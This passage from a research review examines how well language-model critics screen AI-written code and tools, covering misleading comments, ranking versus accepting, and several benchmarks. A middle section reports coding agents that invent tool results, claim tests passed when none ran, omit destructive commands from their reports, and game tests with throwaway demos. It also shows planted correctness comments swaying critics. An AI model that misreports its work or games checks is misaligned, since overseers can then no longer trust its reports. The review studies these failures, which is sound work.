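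On average, false comments cut accuracy by 13.5 percentage points, false messages in print statements by 13.3, and plausible but false hints about the result by 11.1. The table shows some of the models' results on the human-written programs when they answered without reasoning first.

| Model | Accuracy on unaltered code | Change with false comments | Change with false print messages | Change with false hints |
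|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.8% | −7.1 | −7.9 | −32.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.8% | −28.0 | −23.2 | −20.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66.0% | −34.2 | −33.2 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o | 64.5% | −18.8 | −15.7 | −17.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 50.7% | −7.5 | −10.1 | −13.0 |

No model in the table resisted every change. Claude 3.5 Sonnet handled false comments well but lost 32 points to false hints, while Gemini 2.0 Flash showed the opposite pattern. Llama 3.1 405B was fairly steady, but its accuracy was much lower to begin with. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect but did not remove it. Three models trained to reason at length, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, held up better under most changes but used two to three times as many tokens to resolve the contradictions. QwQ-32B sometimes got stuck and produced more than 12,000 redundant tokens.

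Accurate names help a model follow code. When Lam and colleagues replaced meaningful names with placeholders, accuracy fell by 8.2 points on the human-written programs but only 2.4 on the model-written ones, whose functions were already called `f`. But names can also mislead a critic screening code, because a name like `median` creates the same expectation whether or not the function computes a median.

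These experiments tested predictions of output. A wrong prediction could lead a critic to accept faulty code or reject correct code, so the size of the drop doesn't translate directly into either error rate.

### How comments change the verdict

*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) directly tests whether a self-claim changes a verdict. The researchers collected human-written solutions to beginner programming-contest problems in five languages, with 200 correct and 200 wrong programs per language, and removed all the original comments. Six models then judged the programs with and without one added comment declaring the code correct. The table shows the effect on four of the models for Python.

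| Critic | False acceptance, without → with the claim | False rejection, without → with the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.9% → 49.0% | 15.3% → 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.5% → 48.2% | 20.3% → 11.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.3% → 34.7% | 35.8% → 17.2% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 16.5% → 41.9% | 51.0% → 16.7% |

Moon and colleagues added the comment to both correct and wrong programs, so it carried no information about which were correct, but all four critics accepted more of both. Their overall accuracy changed much less than their error rates. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 73.9% to 71.6%, while Llama's rose from 66.3% to 70.7% because half the programs were correct and Llama had been rejecting too many of those. The comment seems mainly to have lowered the critics' threshold for accepting code. That is still a problem in screening, because it lets whoever wrote the code move the threshold.

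A comment that misdescribed the task had the opposite effect. GPT-4o's false rejection rate on Python rose from 15.3% to 39.5%, and its false acceptance rate fell from 36.9% to 17.5%. Moon and colleagues count the extra rejections of correct programs as errors because the code still solves the original problem. For a tool library, I'd hesitate to call them all mistakes, since a false description can mislead whoever maintains the tool later. A critic that reported "correct code, wrong comment" would be more useful than one that only accepts or rejects.

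Moon and colleagues also prompted Gemini 2.0 Flash to write test cases before judging. With this prompt, the claim of correctness raised false acceptance by 6.7 points instead of 11.7. But when no claim was present, the prompt raised false rejection from 20.3% to 36.2%.

The critics in this study date from 2024 and early 2025, and current models may be less easily influenced. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a field report on evaluation failures, still lists descriptive comments, clean structure and idiomatic names among the features that critics overrate. In one of its cases, the critic gave 4 out of 5 where a person gave 2, but a single case doesn't show how common the problem is. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) also treats presentation cues as a possible confounder in automated code evaluation.

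No published experiment seems to have tested more specific self-claims, such as the comment in `median` about [3, 1, 2], or self-claims in tools from an agent's library. A specific claim might be more persuasive because it looks like evidence. One simple precaution is to remove self-claims before the critic reads the code, while keeping the docstring it needs to judge the code against.

### Descriptions derived from the code

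Descriptions can expose many bugs if they come from the code itself. In *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 write programs for 148 difficult Python tasks. They then translated each program into structured English, mostly by fixed rules that preserve the order of steps and how data moves. Two experienced programmers judged whether each bug was recognisable from the English version.

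They could recognise 156 of 191 bugs (82%) in DeepSeek's programs and 169 of 203 (83%) in Claude's. For 86% to 90% of these, the faulty line and a few lines around it were enough. The rest mostly involved details of Python or its libraries, such as the choice of a library function, the meaning of an argument or a side effect. The English version can show that a program calls a function, but a reader still has to know what that function does.

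A docstring can't show whether the code works. The author's docstring for `median`, for example, gives the intended result. A description derived from the code would be more like "sort the list, then return the item at half its length, rounded down", and a reader who doesn't know Python could ask what happens when the length is even. Yuan and colleagues warn that an ordinary model-written summary may lose the details that matter, so asking another model to explain the code isn't equivalent to deriving such a description.

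The figures are best read as an upper limit on what a critic model might find. The programmers were human, knew that each program was faulty, and could see the tests, the error message and the code as well as the description.

Nearly half of the recognisable bugs (44% to 47%) came from tasks that left something unspecified. For example, a program might silently return a fallback value when the user wanted an error. A critic could detect that choice in the description, but it can't determine which behaviour the user wanted if it has only the same incomplete task. The useful output would then be a question for the user, which is how Yuan and colleagues' system handles suspicious lines.

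### Whether agents' claims are true

Agents sometimes describe the result of a tool call when no tool has run. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, studied 13 agents with simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. The rate of these false reports was zero for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5% for Hermes 3 (8B). These are lower bounds, because the rule used to identify false reports missed about a third of those that a model judge flagged.

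The harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, caused much of this. In 462 of the 469 runs where a proprietary model called no tool, it had written a tool request and a final answer in the same output. The harness accepted the answer and never executed the request. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this harness but in 93.5% with a standard function-calling interface. The rates therefore don't measure how often these models invent results in general.

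A model's claims about its own tool use are hard to check without a log. Three people labelled a sample of the runs after seeing the task descriptions but not the correct tool outputs. They agreed closely with one another but accepted eight answers from runs in which no tool had executed. A panel of three model judges also erred in a separate set of runs. It marked 29.4% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers as correct, while a program that checked the logged calls and their results accepted 5.6%. The panel was too strict with o3-mini, accepting 48.6% of its answers when the program accepted 77.1%.

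Evidence about false claims is thinner for coding agents. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) compared the final messages of 14 agent set-ups with their command logs, over 18 runs each. It checked for three faults: a claim that tests passed when none had run, a destructive command that the message left out, and file edits with almost no explanation. Gemini CLI had at least one of these faults in five runs and Claude Code in two, while most set-ups had none. Because Parikh pools the three faults, the rate of false test claims could be lower. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) confirmed 13 exaggerated claims in its experiments with four coding agents, including two in which the agent claimed to have finished although no hidden test passed.

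A more common problem may be a true claim that gives a critic little information. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examined a sample in which coding agents ran tests on 99.7% of requests. Neither running the project's own test suite nor ending on a passing run was associated with fewer "silent misses".

In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents extend software over several stages. Their last test run passed in 73.8% of stages, but only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests for the new feature, compared with 50.4% of all stages. When the last run failed, the work still passed the hidden tests 45.2% of the time. A critic that believed every honest report of a passing test would therefore hardly do better than one that ignored them all.

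The reliability of a passing self-test depends somewhat on what the agent tested. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined the first passing self-test in 893 runs of Qwen3.6-27B. The agent's patch passed the hidden tests 72% of the time when it had run the file or module that contained them, and 60% of the time when it had run only its own script or other tests from the project. A report that "tests pass" is therefore more useful to a critic if the agent names the tests, but even in the better case 28% of patches were faulty.

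Tests can also pass without the requested code. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents that could consult the tests while working passed them with a throwaway demo and left the requested library unused or missing. An agent's claim that the tests passed would then be true, even though the code didn't fit its description.

A critic can judge a patch better when it has a test result that doesn't come from the patch's author. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) describes a critic that saw only a patch and missed that a behaviour was absent. Given a failing test that someone else had run, the critic rejected the patch for the right reason. Such a test nearly gives away the answer, though, and tests written by a model are less reliable. Rejecting a patch was right 82% of the time when a model-written test failed on both the original code and the patch, but accepting one was right only 30%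 of the time when the test passed.

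## Why ranking candidates is easier than accepting one

Much of the research on critics tests whether they can write a useful critique for a person or choose the best of several candidates, not whether they can accept or reject a single piece of code. A critic can do well at the first two tasks and still be bad at screening.

### Perfect choices, useless verdicts

Suppose a critic scores every correct program 0.95 and every defective one 0.90. Given one of each, it always picks the correct program. But a tool library that admits every program scoring above 0.5 would admit all the defective ones, a false acceptance rate of 100%. A threshold of 0.92 would remove all the errors, but finding it requires a set of programs already known to be correct or defective.

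Sometimes no score threshold separates correct code from incorrect code, because scores can depend on the task as well as the code. In a hypothetical example, a critic gives code of similar quality a higher score on an easy task than on a hard one.

| Task | Score of the correct program | Score of the defective program |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Hard | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The critic still picks the correct program on both tasks. But rejecting the defective program on the easy task requires a threshold above 0.7, which would also reject the correct program on the hard task.

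Choosing is also easier because comparing candidates can reveal their faults. If a critic sees the faulty `median` next to a version that averages the two middle values, the difference points to lists of even length. A critic reading the faulty function alone has to think of that case itself. But a critic that can only choose can't reject every candidate. If one candidate returns the upper middle value and the other returns the lower one, the critic must pick one even though both are wrong on [1, 2, 3, 4].

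### CriticGPT: critiques for people

OpenAI built CriticGPT to help the contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers for use in training. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a model from the GPT-4 family that reads a question and a code answer, then writes comments on quoted pieces of the code.

For most of the training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, although the researchers didn't strictly enforce this. Contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. A reward model learned to predict these rankings, and reinforcement learning trained CriticGPT to write critiques that this model scored highly. Inserting bugs seems to have mattered a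 lot, since critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse. The researchers suspect that contractors agree less about critiques when they have no known bug to check them against.

The test on naturally occurring bugs used ChatGPT code that a contractor had already marked down for a clear fault. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one 62.8% of the time. The human reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code and typically spent about 50 minutes on each answer. On inserted bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques more than 80% of the time. This rate may be higher because CriticGPT trained mostly on inserted bugs and because people found them harder to spot.

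All the code in both tests contained a known bug, so neither test could measure how often CriticGPT would object to correct code. However, its critiques contained imaginary or trivial problems much more often than human critiques did, though less often than ChatGPT's. In one sample, the task is to open files only if they are inside the directory `/safedir`, and the code checks whether the path starts with that text. CriticGPT correctly warns that a similarly named directory, such as `/safedir2`, would pass the check. It also objects that the function opens files only for reading, one of several comments that overstate a problem.

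In another experiment, McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a contractor had rated flawless. When CriticGPT alleged a problem, contractors who read the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without a critique, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time, so the critiques helped people find problems. But rejecting every answer in which CriticGPT alleged a problem would also have thrown out the other 76%, in which the contractor saw no serious fault.

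A search procedure can make the critiques longer or shorter. It forces the model to quote a piece of the code and comment on it, samples four continuations, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest and then forces another comment. Four rounds produce 28 critiques, and the procedure selects the one with the highest value of this sum:

```
reward model's score + length bonus × number of quoted pieces
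```

A larger bonus favours critiques with more comments, which catch more real bugs but also contain more false alarms. The four settings tested averaged two to five comments, and the researchers didn't know which would be best for the contractors. A more basic problem for screening is that the procedure forces at least one comment on every program, so a rule that rejected any program with a comment would reject all of them.

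In a separate test, critiques made no significant difference to how well people chose between two programs. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick which of two solutions to a hard programming-contest problem passed its tests, and they couldn't run the code. The critiques came from an early version of the critic, without the search procedure. The researchers suspect that the critic was at a disadvantage because they had sampled many solutions to find suitable pairs but only one critique per solution.

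They also trained classifiers to predict whether a program contained an inserted bug, a task closer to screening. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. So a critic's written comments can contain information that is not reflected in a related model's verdict. The classifier results are a single average of accuracy on altered and unaltered code, which doesn't show the false acceptance and false rejection rates.

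CriticGPT handled short pieces of code and couldn't look at other files. Some later critics work with agents on whole software projects. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) trains small critics to guide a coding agent while it works. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with hidden tests, the trained critic raised the share of issues resolved by 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points across six agents, and an untrained critic helped less. An agent may recover from bad advice, so these gains don't measure how often the critic would accept a faulty patch.

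### Choosing between two programs

CodeJudgeBench tests how well critics choose between two candidates. Jiang and colleagues built 5,352 pairs from programming-contest problems, with one correct and one incorrect answer in each pair. The candidates are two programs, two repairs of a broken program, or two unit tests, only one of which has the right expected output. The general-purpose models had to write their own answer before comparing the candidates, and they couldn't declare a tie. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for six of the 26 critics. Random guessing would score 50%.

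| Critic | Programs | Repairs | Unit tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.0 | 84.9 | 79.5 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 79.2 | 83.3 | 77.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 76.9 | 78.2 | 74.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.2 | 71.5 | 54.1 |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 59.5 | 59.3 | 49.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.3 | 65.9 | 53.2 |

Models trained to reason at length did best. Even the small Qwen3-8B chose between programs more accurately than Skywork-Critic, a much larger model trained specifically to compare answers.

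The order of the candidates also matters. Each critic was shown every pair in both orders, and swapping the order changed accuracy by up to 14%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to favour the second candidate on all three tasks, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected. The accuracies in the table average the two orders, but showing a critic each pair only once would leave the bias in the results.

Accuracy also depends on which model wrote the code. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly in 90.5% of pairs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 72.9% of pairs written by Gemini 2.5 Pro itself. The other critics were also less accurate on the Gemini pairs on average, so the gap probably doesn't reflect a special weakness in judging its own work.

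Larger groups of candidates are harder still. In one experiment, a generator wrote five programs for each problem, and a critic succeeded only if it always preferred the correct program to every incorrect one. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 82% of cases when Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the programs and in 42% when Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them itself.

Jiang and colleagues report how accurately critics choose between programs, but not their false acceptance or false rejection rates. However, one of their experiments shows a limit on how well some of these critics could screen code. They had critics score each program separately from 1 to 5, then compared the two scores in each pair. QwQ-32B gave the correct program the higher score in 46.1% of pairs and the defective one the higher score in 7.3%. The other 46.6% were ties.

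Two programs with the same score get the same verdict at any threshold, so every tied pair contains exactly one error. A pair scored in the wrong order contains at least one. QwQ-32B's false acceptance and false rejection rates must therefore add up to at least 54% if the verdict depends on this score, for example 27% each. Yet the same model chose correctly in 77% of pairs when it saw both programs together. (The limit applies only to this five-point score. A finer scale or a direct yes-or-no question might do better.)

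Removing all comments from the code lowered the critics' average accuracy from 70.3% to 69.3%. Deleting every comment to remove self-claims may therefore make critics slightly less accurate.

### The OpenHands critic: scoring a whole work record

A critic for agents can evaluate how an agent produced its code as well as the code itself. OpenHands, a company that makes coding agents, announced such a critic in March 2026. It reads the record of an agent's work, from the user's request through each action and its result until the agent signals that it has finished. OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) recommends using the critic's score both to choose among several attempts and to accept an attempt if its score is above a threshold.

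Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the critic in the paper behind the announcement, *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 150,000 records of work from real use. Only about 4% had a label for code survival, the share of the agent's lines that remained in the final merged change. To use the rest, they had OpenAI's o3 mark each record for 24 features, such as insufficient testing or a frustrated reply from the user. The critic learned to predict both these features and success.

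Success in real use was hard to predict. The researchers measured the critics' predictions with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The critic reached 0.69 for code survival, while critics trained only on benchmark runs scored 0.45 to 0.48. One reason may be that warning signs from benchmarks predict failure less well in real use. On SWE-bench, runs marked for insufficient testing succeeded 21 percentage points less often than other runs, but in real use the difference was only 1 point.

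In the selection test, the critic chose among eight attempts at each SWE-bench Verified issue, four by an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four by one using Claude Opus 4.5. On the 148 issues where some attempts succeeded and others failed, it picked a successful attempt 73.8% of the time, against 57.9% for a random pick. That is the 15.9-point gain advertised in the announcement. Over all 500 issues, the gain is less than 5 points, because the choice made no difference on the other 352.

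Part of that gain may come from the critic telling the two agents apart. When the critic chose among four attempts by one agent, the gain was only 3.9 points with Sonnet and 2.6 with Opus. Having four candidates instead of eight also limits the possible gain, so the comparison isn't exact.

The paper also tests acceptance, although not in isolation. The critic scores up to eight attempts, one at a time, and accepts the first that scores above 0.5. On the same 148 issues, this improved on random selection by 17.7 points and needed 1.35 attempts on average. About a quarter of the issues still ended with a failed attempt, even though at least one of the eight had succeeded.

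Several critics in the paper performed very differently at ranking and accepting. One, trained only on benchmark runs, did 12.3 points worse than chance when choosing among eight attempts, but 12.9 points better than chance when it accepted the first attempt it scored above 0.5. This could happen if it gave clearly bad runs low scores but put the remaining ones in the wrong order. Three of the critics had the same AUC on SWE-bench, 0.62, but chose correctly among eight attempts 73.8%, 63.6% and 45.6% of the time. AUC alone doesn't show how well a critic chooses among attempts at the same issue, because it mostly compares attempts at different issues.

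Wang, Chen and colleagues report precision, the share of accepted runs that succeeded, and recall, the share of successful runs that the critic accepted, but not a false acceptance rate. On SWE-bench, the OpenHands critic has a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.98, so it falsely rejects only 2% of successful runs. Another critic in the comparison has a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 1.00, which suggests that it accepts almost everything and that about 69% of the runs succeeded. Accepting every run would then give a precision of 0.69, barely below the OpenHands critic's. These rounded figures imply that the OpenHands critic accepts roughly nine in ten failed runs.

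That estimate probably reflects a threshold below 0.5. If the critic had accepted that many runs in the one-at-a-time test, it would have averaged fewer than 1.35 attempts. A stricter threshold would reject more failures but also more successes. For real use, the same calculation gives a false rejection rate of 13% and a false acceptance rate of about two-thirds. "Success" there means the agent's code survived, which doesn't mean it was correct.

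### LLM-as-a-Verifier: finer scores for choosing

Tied scores make it harder for a critic to choose between candidates, and they can arise when the critic discards information. A language model assigns a probability to every score it might give, but an ordinary critic reports only the one it chooses. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the average of all possible scores, weighted by their probabilities.

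Suppose a critic gives one attempt a 60% chance of scoring 5 and a 40% chance of scoring 4, and gives another a 55% chance of scoring 5 and a 45% chance of scoring 3. The two attempts tie on their most likely score, which is 5, but the first ranks higher on weighted average, with 4.6 against 4.1.

In the full method, the critic scores each attempt on a 20-point scale against three criteria: whether it meets the requirements, whether its output has the right form and whether the logs show signs of failure. The critic scores each criterion eight times, and the method averages the 24 results. The critic always scores attempts in pairs. To reduce the effect of order, the method first arranges the attempts in a random ring and compares neighbours, so that each attempt is shown first in one pair and second in another. It then compares the leading attempts with the rest.

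Gemini 2.5 Flash served as the critic in two coding tests. On Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks, GPT-5.5 made five attempts at each task. On SWE-bench Verified, three models made one attempt each. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | Average single attempt | Critic's choice | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2 | 83.1 | 86.5 | 92.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 76.1 | 78.2 | 84.4 |

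The critic achieved 38% of the possible improvement on Terminal-Bench and 25% on SWE-bench. Using only Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest of the three models, would have solved 76.8% of SWE-bench tasks, 1.4 points less than using the critic. Gains were larger with a weaker agent and more attempts. With 20 attempts per Terminal-Bench task, the success rate rose from 52.6% to 67.1%.

Finer scores break ties, but not always correctly. In one task, an agent had to speed up a database query without changing its output. In one of two attempts, the agent never properly compared the new output with the old, and that attempt failed the hidden test. Kwok and colleagues had the critic score the pair 100 times.

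| Scoring method | Correct attempt higher | Tie | Failed attempt higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely score, 5-point scale | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Weighted average, 5-point scale | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Weighted average, 20-point scale | 77 | 0 | 23 |

The critic flagged the missing comparison but classed it as a minor flaw. In the paper's example of a tie, both attempts received the full score of 5, so a rule that accepted a score of 5 would have accepted the failed attempt. A finer scale might score the failed attempt slightly below the correct one, which would be enough to choose between them but not necessarily enough to reject the failed one.

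The method turns the difference between two attempts' scores into a probability that one attempt is better. This probability doesn't indicate whether either attempt is correct. Scores run from 0 to 1, so the formula, 1 / (1 + e^−difference), gives at most 73%, when one attempt scores 1 and the other 0. This limit doesn't affect a ranking, which depends only on the order of the attempts. The paper also describes the finer scores as better "calibrated", but it shows that they separate correct attempts from incorrect ones more clearly, not that a score matches the chance of success.

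Kwok and colleagues also suggest using the score to monitor an agent's progress, which is closer to judging a single attempt. The score rose almost as steadily in failed attempts as in successful ones (the rank correlation between score and step was 0.77 and 0.85, respectively), so a rising score is only a weak sign that an attempt will succeed.

The published results for code include gains from selection and accuracy in comparing pairs, but not false acceptance or false rejection rates. Those rates would matter because sometimes every candidate fails. All five attempts failed on 7.9% of Terminal-Bench tasks, and all three failed on 15.6% of SWE-bench tasks. In those cases, even a perfect selector returns faulty work, and only a critic that could reject every candidate would prevent it.

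## Whether tools that pass screening work in use

A critic that can reject every candidate may keep some faulty tools out of a library, but a tool it accepts can still fail when an agent uses it later. How often that happens depends on what "works" means, and researchers use the word in at least four senses. A tool can work in one sense but not the others.

### Four meanings of "works"

| Meaning | How to find out | The faulty `median` |
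|---|---|---|
| It runs | Call it once | Yes, on any list with at least one number |
| It solved the task that prompted it | Check the answer to that task | Yes, if the task's list had an odd length |
| It is right on new inputs | Run held-out tests | Not on even-length lists with two different middle values |
| It improves the agent's results | Compare the agent's success with and without it | Depends on the tasks and on what the agent would do otherwise |

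A tool that is right on new inputs doesn't necessarily improve the agent's results. A correct `median` adds nothing if the agent never calls it or would have written the same code itself. It can also do harm, because each extra tool makes it harder for the agent to choose the right one. A `median` that is wrong on even-length lists might help an agent that usually guesses medians, as long as most of its lists have an odd length, but an agent that would otherwise call the correct function in Python's `statistics` module is worse off with it.

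### What systems check at admission

Li groups the checks used on agents' skill libraries by what each one can observe. The table gives the main kinds.

| Check | What it observes | What can get through |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and trial runs | Behaviour on chosen inputs | Faults on other inputs |
| A critic or a panel of critics | The candidate's text, and sometimes a record of its use | Plausible candidates that satisfy the criteria but don't work |
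| Rollback | Success on recent tasks after the change | Faults that those tasks don't trigger |
| Measured usefulness | Results over a longer period of use | Harmful candidates, until enough evidence builds up |
| Security review | Signs of an attack | Ordinary mistakes |

Tests and trial runs mostly show that a tool runs or that it solved its original task. Rollback and measured usefulness come closer to showing whether the tool helps the agent, but they are available only once it is in use. Some systems therefore admit a candidate tool on trial and promote, demote or remove it later.

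A trial can be very short. One system in the survey, PSN, reverses a change if success on three recent tasks drops by more than 20%. If each task either passes or fails, one additional failure triggers the reversal, and that failure may be bad luck. A trial this short would also usually miss a fault that occurs rarely.

There is good evidence that some check is better than none. Li reports that when CoEvoSkills ran without the model that checks its candidate skills, its pass rate on SkillsBench, a benchmark of how much skills help agents, fell from 71.1% to 41.1%. When SkillWeaver's developers removed the steps that practise and verify new skills, the system did worse on its hardest web tasks than an agent with no skill library. These experiments compare whole systems, and many of the skills are written instructions, so the results don't show how many faulty tools a critic lets through.

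### Tools that fail on new inputs

*Beyond Task Completion* (Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, 2026) tested the tools themselves. Its benchmark, EvolveTool-Bench, gives an agent sessions of 11 tasks in a fixed order. The agent starts with a few supplied tools, can write more, and keeps them until the session ends. Two tasks need something the supplied tools can't do, and later tasks offer chances to reuse or combine the new tools. The main results cover eight sessions of data conversion and numerical work, with 51 tasks whose answers a program can check.

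All the agents used Claude Haiku 4.5, and each ran every session three times. Three of the five set-ups wrote tools:

- One-Shot added each function as the model first wrote it.
- ToolMaker-style had the model diagnose problems and rewrite the function.
- CREATOR-style had the model decide whether it needed a tool before working on the task.

The last two are adaptations of published systems, and the researchers warn against judging the originals by these results. The remaining two set-ups wrote no tools. One used only the supplied tools, and the other also kept hints in ordinary language.

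Kaliyev and Maryanskyy then repeated the experiment, saved every tool, and ran each one on 10 to 22 inputs the agent had never seen, including ordinary inputs and edge cases.

| Set-up | Tools saved | Right on at least one held-out input | Average correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-Shot | 119 | 0 | 0.000 |
| ToolMaker-style | 19 | 0 | 0.000 |
| CREATOR-style | 84 | 7 | 0.049 |
| Total | 222 | 7 | 0.018 |

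Of the 222 tools, 215 (97%) were wrong on every held-out input. Hand-written versions passed all 16 test suites, so impossible tests don't explain the failures. The researchers found two test entries that no tool could have passed, but fixing them changed none of the generated tools' scores. Haiku could also write a tool that passed, since in all three runs of one session the CREATOR-style agent wrote a record validator that was right on every held-out input.

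The 97% figure is less reliable than it looks because the 222 tools provide far fewer than 222 independent results. They cover at most 16 capabilities, and repeated runs of a session often had much the same outcome. The three copies of the validator probably account for three of the seven successes.

The scoring may also count some correct tools as failures. It tests each tool on everything its original task required, so a helper function that does a smaller job correctly could score zero. One-Shot saved about five tools per session, although only two tasks in each session were meant to require a new one, so some of its tools may well be helpers. One of the paper's example tools by Claude Sonnet, a larger model, only computes an authentication code for a message. It scored zero for correctness but was probably never meant to do the whole task.

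Kaliyev and Maryanskyy describe the failed tools as running cleanly but returning wrong values. This slightly overstates how well the tools ran, because they got through only about 52% of the edge cases without crashing. Many therefore don't work even in the weakest sense, which is to run without crashing.

The difference between solving a task and being right on new inputs is clearest for tools that attempt the whole job. One Haiku tool, meant to decode a binary format called ABR, was wrong on all 12 held-out inputs, even though the session passed half of its checked tasks and showed no sign that the tool was faulty. A tool can still produce the right answer to a task if it fits that task's input and little else.

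Sonnet produced a more striking case with the same format. It wrote a decoder and a file of tests for it, and the decoder scored 0.50 on those tests. The session scored 0.95, but the decoder scored 0.00 on the hidden tests. Its own tests were a warning in this case, and a rule that required the tool to pass all of them would have kept it out. (The 0.95 is hard to interpret. That session has six tasks with checkable answers, and no share of six comes to 0.95, so the researchers may have scored it differently from the Haiku sessions.)

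The sessions used an executable check rather than a critic, so none of these results measure how well a critic performs. The check tested the answers to tasks, not the tools. The 97% is not a false acceptance rate for that check either, because only 31% to 34% of the checked tasks passed, and many of the faulty tools may have come from tasks that failed. The paper doesn't report how many came from tasks that passed.

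The tools also made little difference to the agents' results. In the original experiment, One-Shot passed 35.8% of the checked tasks, the agent with only supplied tools passed 33.7%, and CREATOR-style passed 28.7%. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 8 to 13 percentage points, so smaller benefits or harms remain possible. About two-thirds of the calls to existing tools occurred in tasks the agents failed, but the rate was the same for the agent with only supplied tools, which suggests that task difficulty was at least part of the reason.

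The benchmark also scores the quality of each tool's code, and some of the Sonnet tools did well on quality while failing every hidden test. One of them, which computes a CRC32 checksum (a number used to detect damaged data), scored 1.00 for quality and 0.00 for correctness. The overall score is an average over four measures, so good code quality can make up for wrong answers. The checksum tool got 0.75 overall, while a statistics tool with a correctness of 0.50 got 0.62.

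### Tools that passed a critic

*TOOLSMITH* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a critic to decide which tools enter the library. Its agents answer questions about images by searching the web, and start with eight tools for tasks such as reverse image search and reading text in a picture. ToolSmith collects the questions an agent got wrong and asks a model whether a new tool would have helped. It groups similar failures, picks one from each group and has a model write a tool for it.

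Each candidate first faces an executable check. A program scans the code for forbidden operations and runs it once on a dummy input, with a limit of ten seconds. This shows that the tool runs, but not that its output is right. A critic then reads the code and gives it a score from 0 to 5 on each of four questions:

- Do the declared inputs drive the logic, or does the code contain fixed answers?
- Does the description cover a class of questions, or only one particular case?
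- Does the code handle empty and invalid inputs?
- Does the tool address the question that the agent originally failed?

A tool passes if its average score is at least 3 and no score is below 1. Scores of 5, 5, 1 and 1 are enough, even if one of the 1s is for addressing the original question. None of the four scores measures whether the tool returns correct answers. When either check rejects a candidate, the generator receives a short explanation and can revise the code up to twice. Sun and colleagues observed that most retries either passed on the second attempt or stayed wrong for the same reason. A final step removes tools whose descriptions closely match an existing one.

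The researchers compared tools made by three generators on two benchmarks, FVQA and MMSearch. The table gives the percentage of questions that each agent answered correctly, averaged over three runs. GPT-4o graded each answer by comparing it with the correct one. The 8B and 32B models are versions of Qwen3-VL.

| Who wrote the added tools | FVQA: 8B agent | FVQA: 32B agent | FVQA: GPT-5 agent | MMSearch: 8B agent | MMSearch: 32B agent | MMSearch: GPT-5 agent |
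|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added tools | 55.00 | 62.67 | 55.00 | 51.46 | 62.57 | 56.14 |
| 8B model | 52.00 | 60.67 | 54.00 | 48.54 | 60.82 | 54.97 |
| 32B model | 56.00 | 63.17 | 55.20 | 53.22 | 63.16 | 56.73 |
| GPT-5 | 58.00 | 64.55 | 56.10 | 55.56 | 64.33 | 57.31 |

The tools made by GPT-5 and those made by the 8B model had passed the same two kinds of check. On FVQA, GPT-5's tools raised the 8B agent's score from 55.00% to 58.00%, while the 8B model's tools lowered it to 52.00%. The 8B model's tools lowered the score of every agent on both benchmarks.

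Sun and colleagues present this comparison as an illustration rather than a statistical claim, because they had the resources to run it on only two benchmarks. MMSearch has 171 questions, so the 8B agent's drop there is about five questions. FVQA has 1,800, so the three-point drop is 54 questions. All six results are drops, but they aren't independent evidence, since a few bad tools in one set may have caused them all.

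In a separate test on 300 training questions, the pass rate in the checks was 68% for candidates from GPT-5, 81% for those from the 32B model and 29% for those from the 8B model. These rates include candidates that ToolSmith skipped as duplicates, which may explain why GPT-5 had a lower rate than the 32B model.

| Generator | Candidates | Passed both checks | Skipped as duplicates | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
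| GPT-5 | 73 | 50 | 23 | 0 |
| 32B model | 83 | 67 | 6 | 10 |
| 8B model | 83 | 24 | 17 | 42 |

If the columns don't overlap, as GPT-5's total suggests, the checks eventually passed everything GPT-5 wrote except duplicates. They passed 87% of the 32B model's tools and 36% of the 8B model's. So the checks did distinguish a weak generator from a strong one, and they rejected most of the 8B model's tools, but the tools that passed still did more harm than good.

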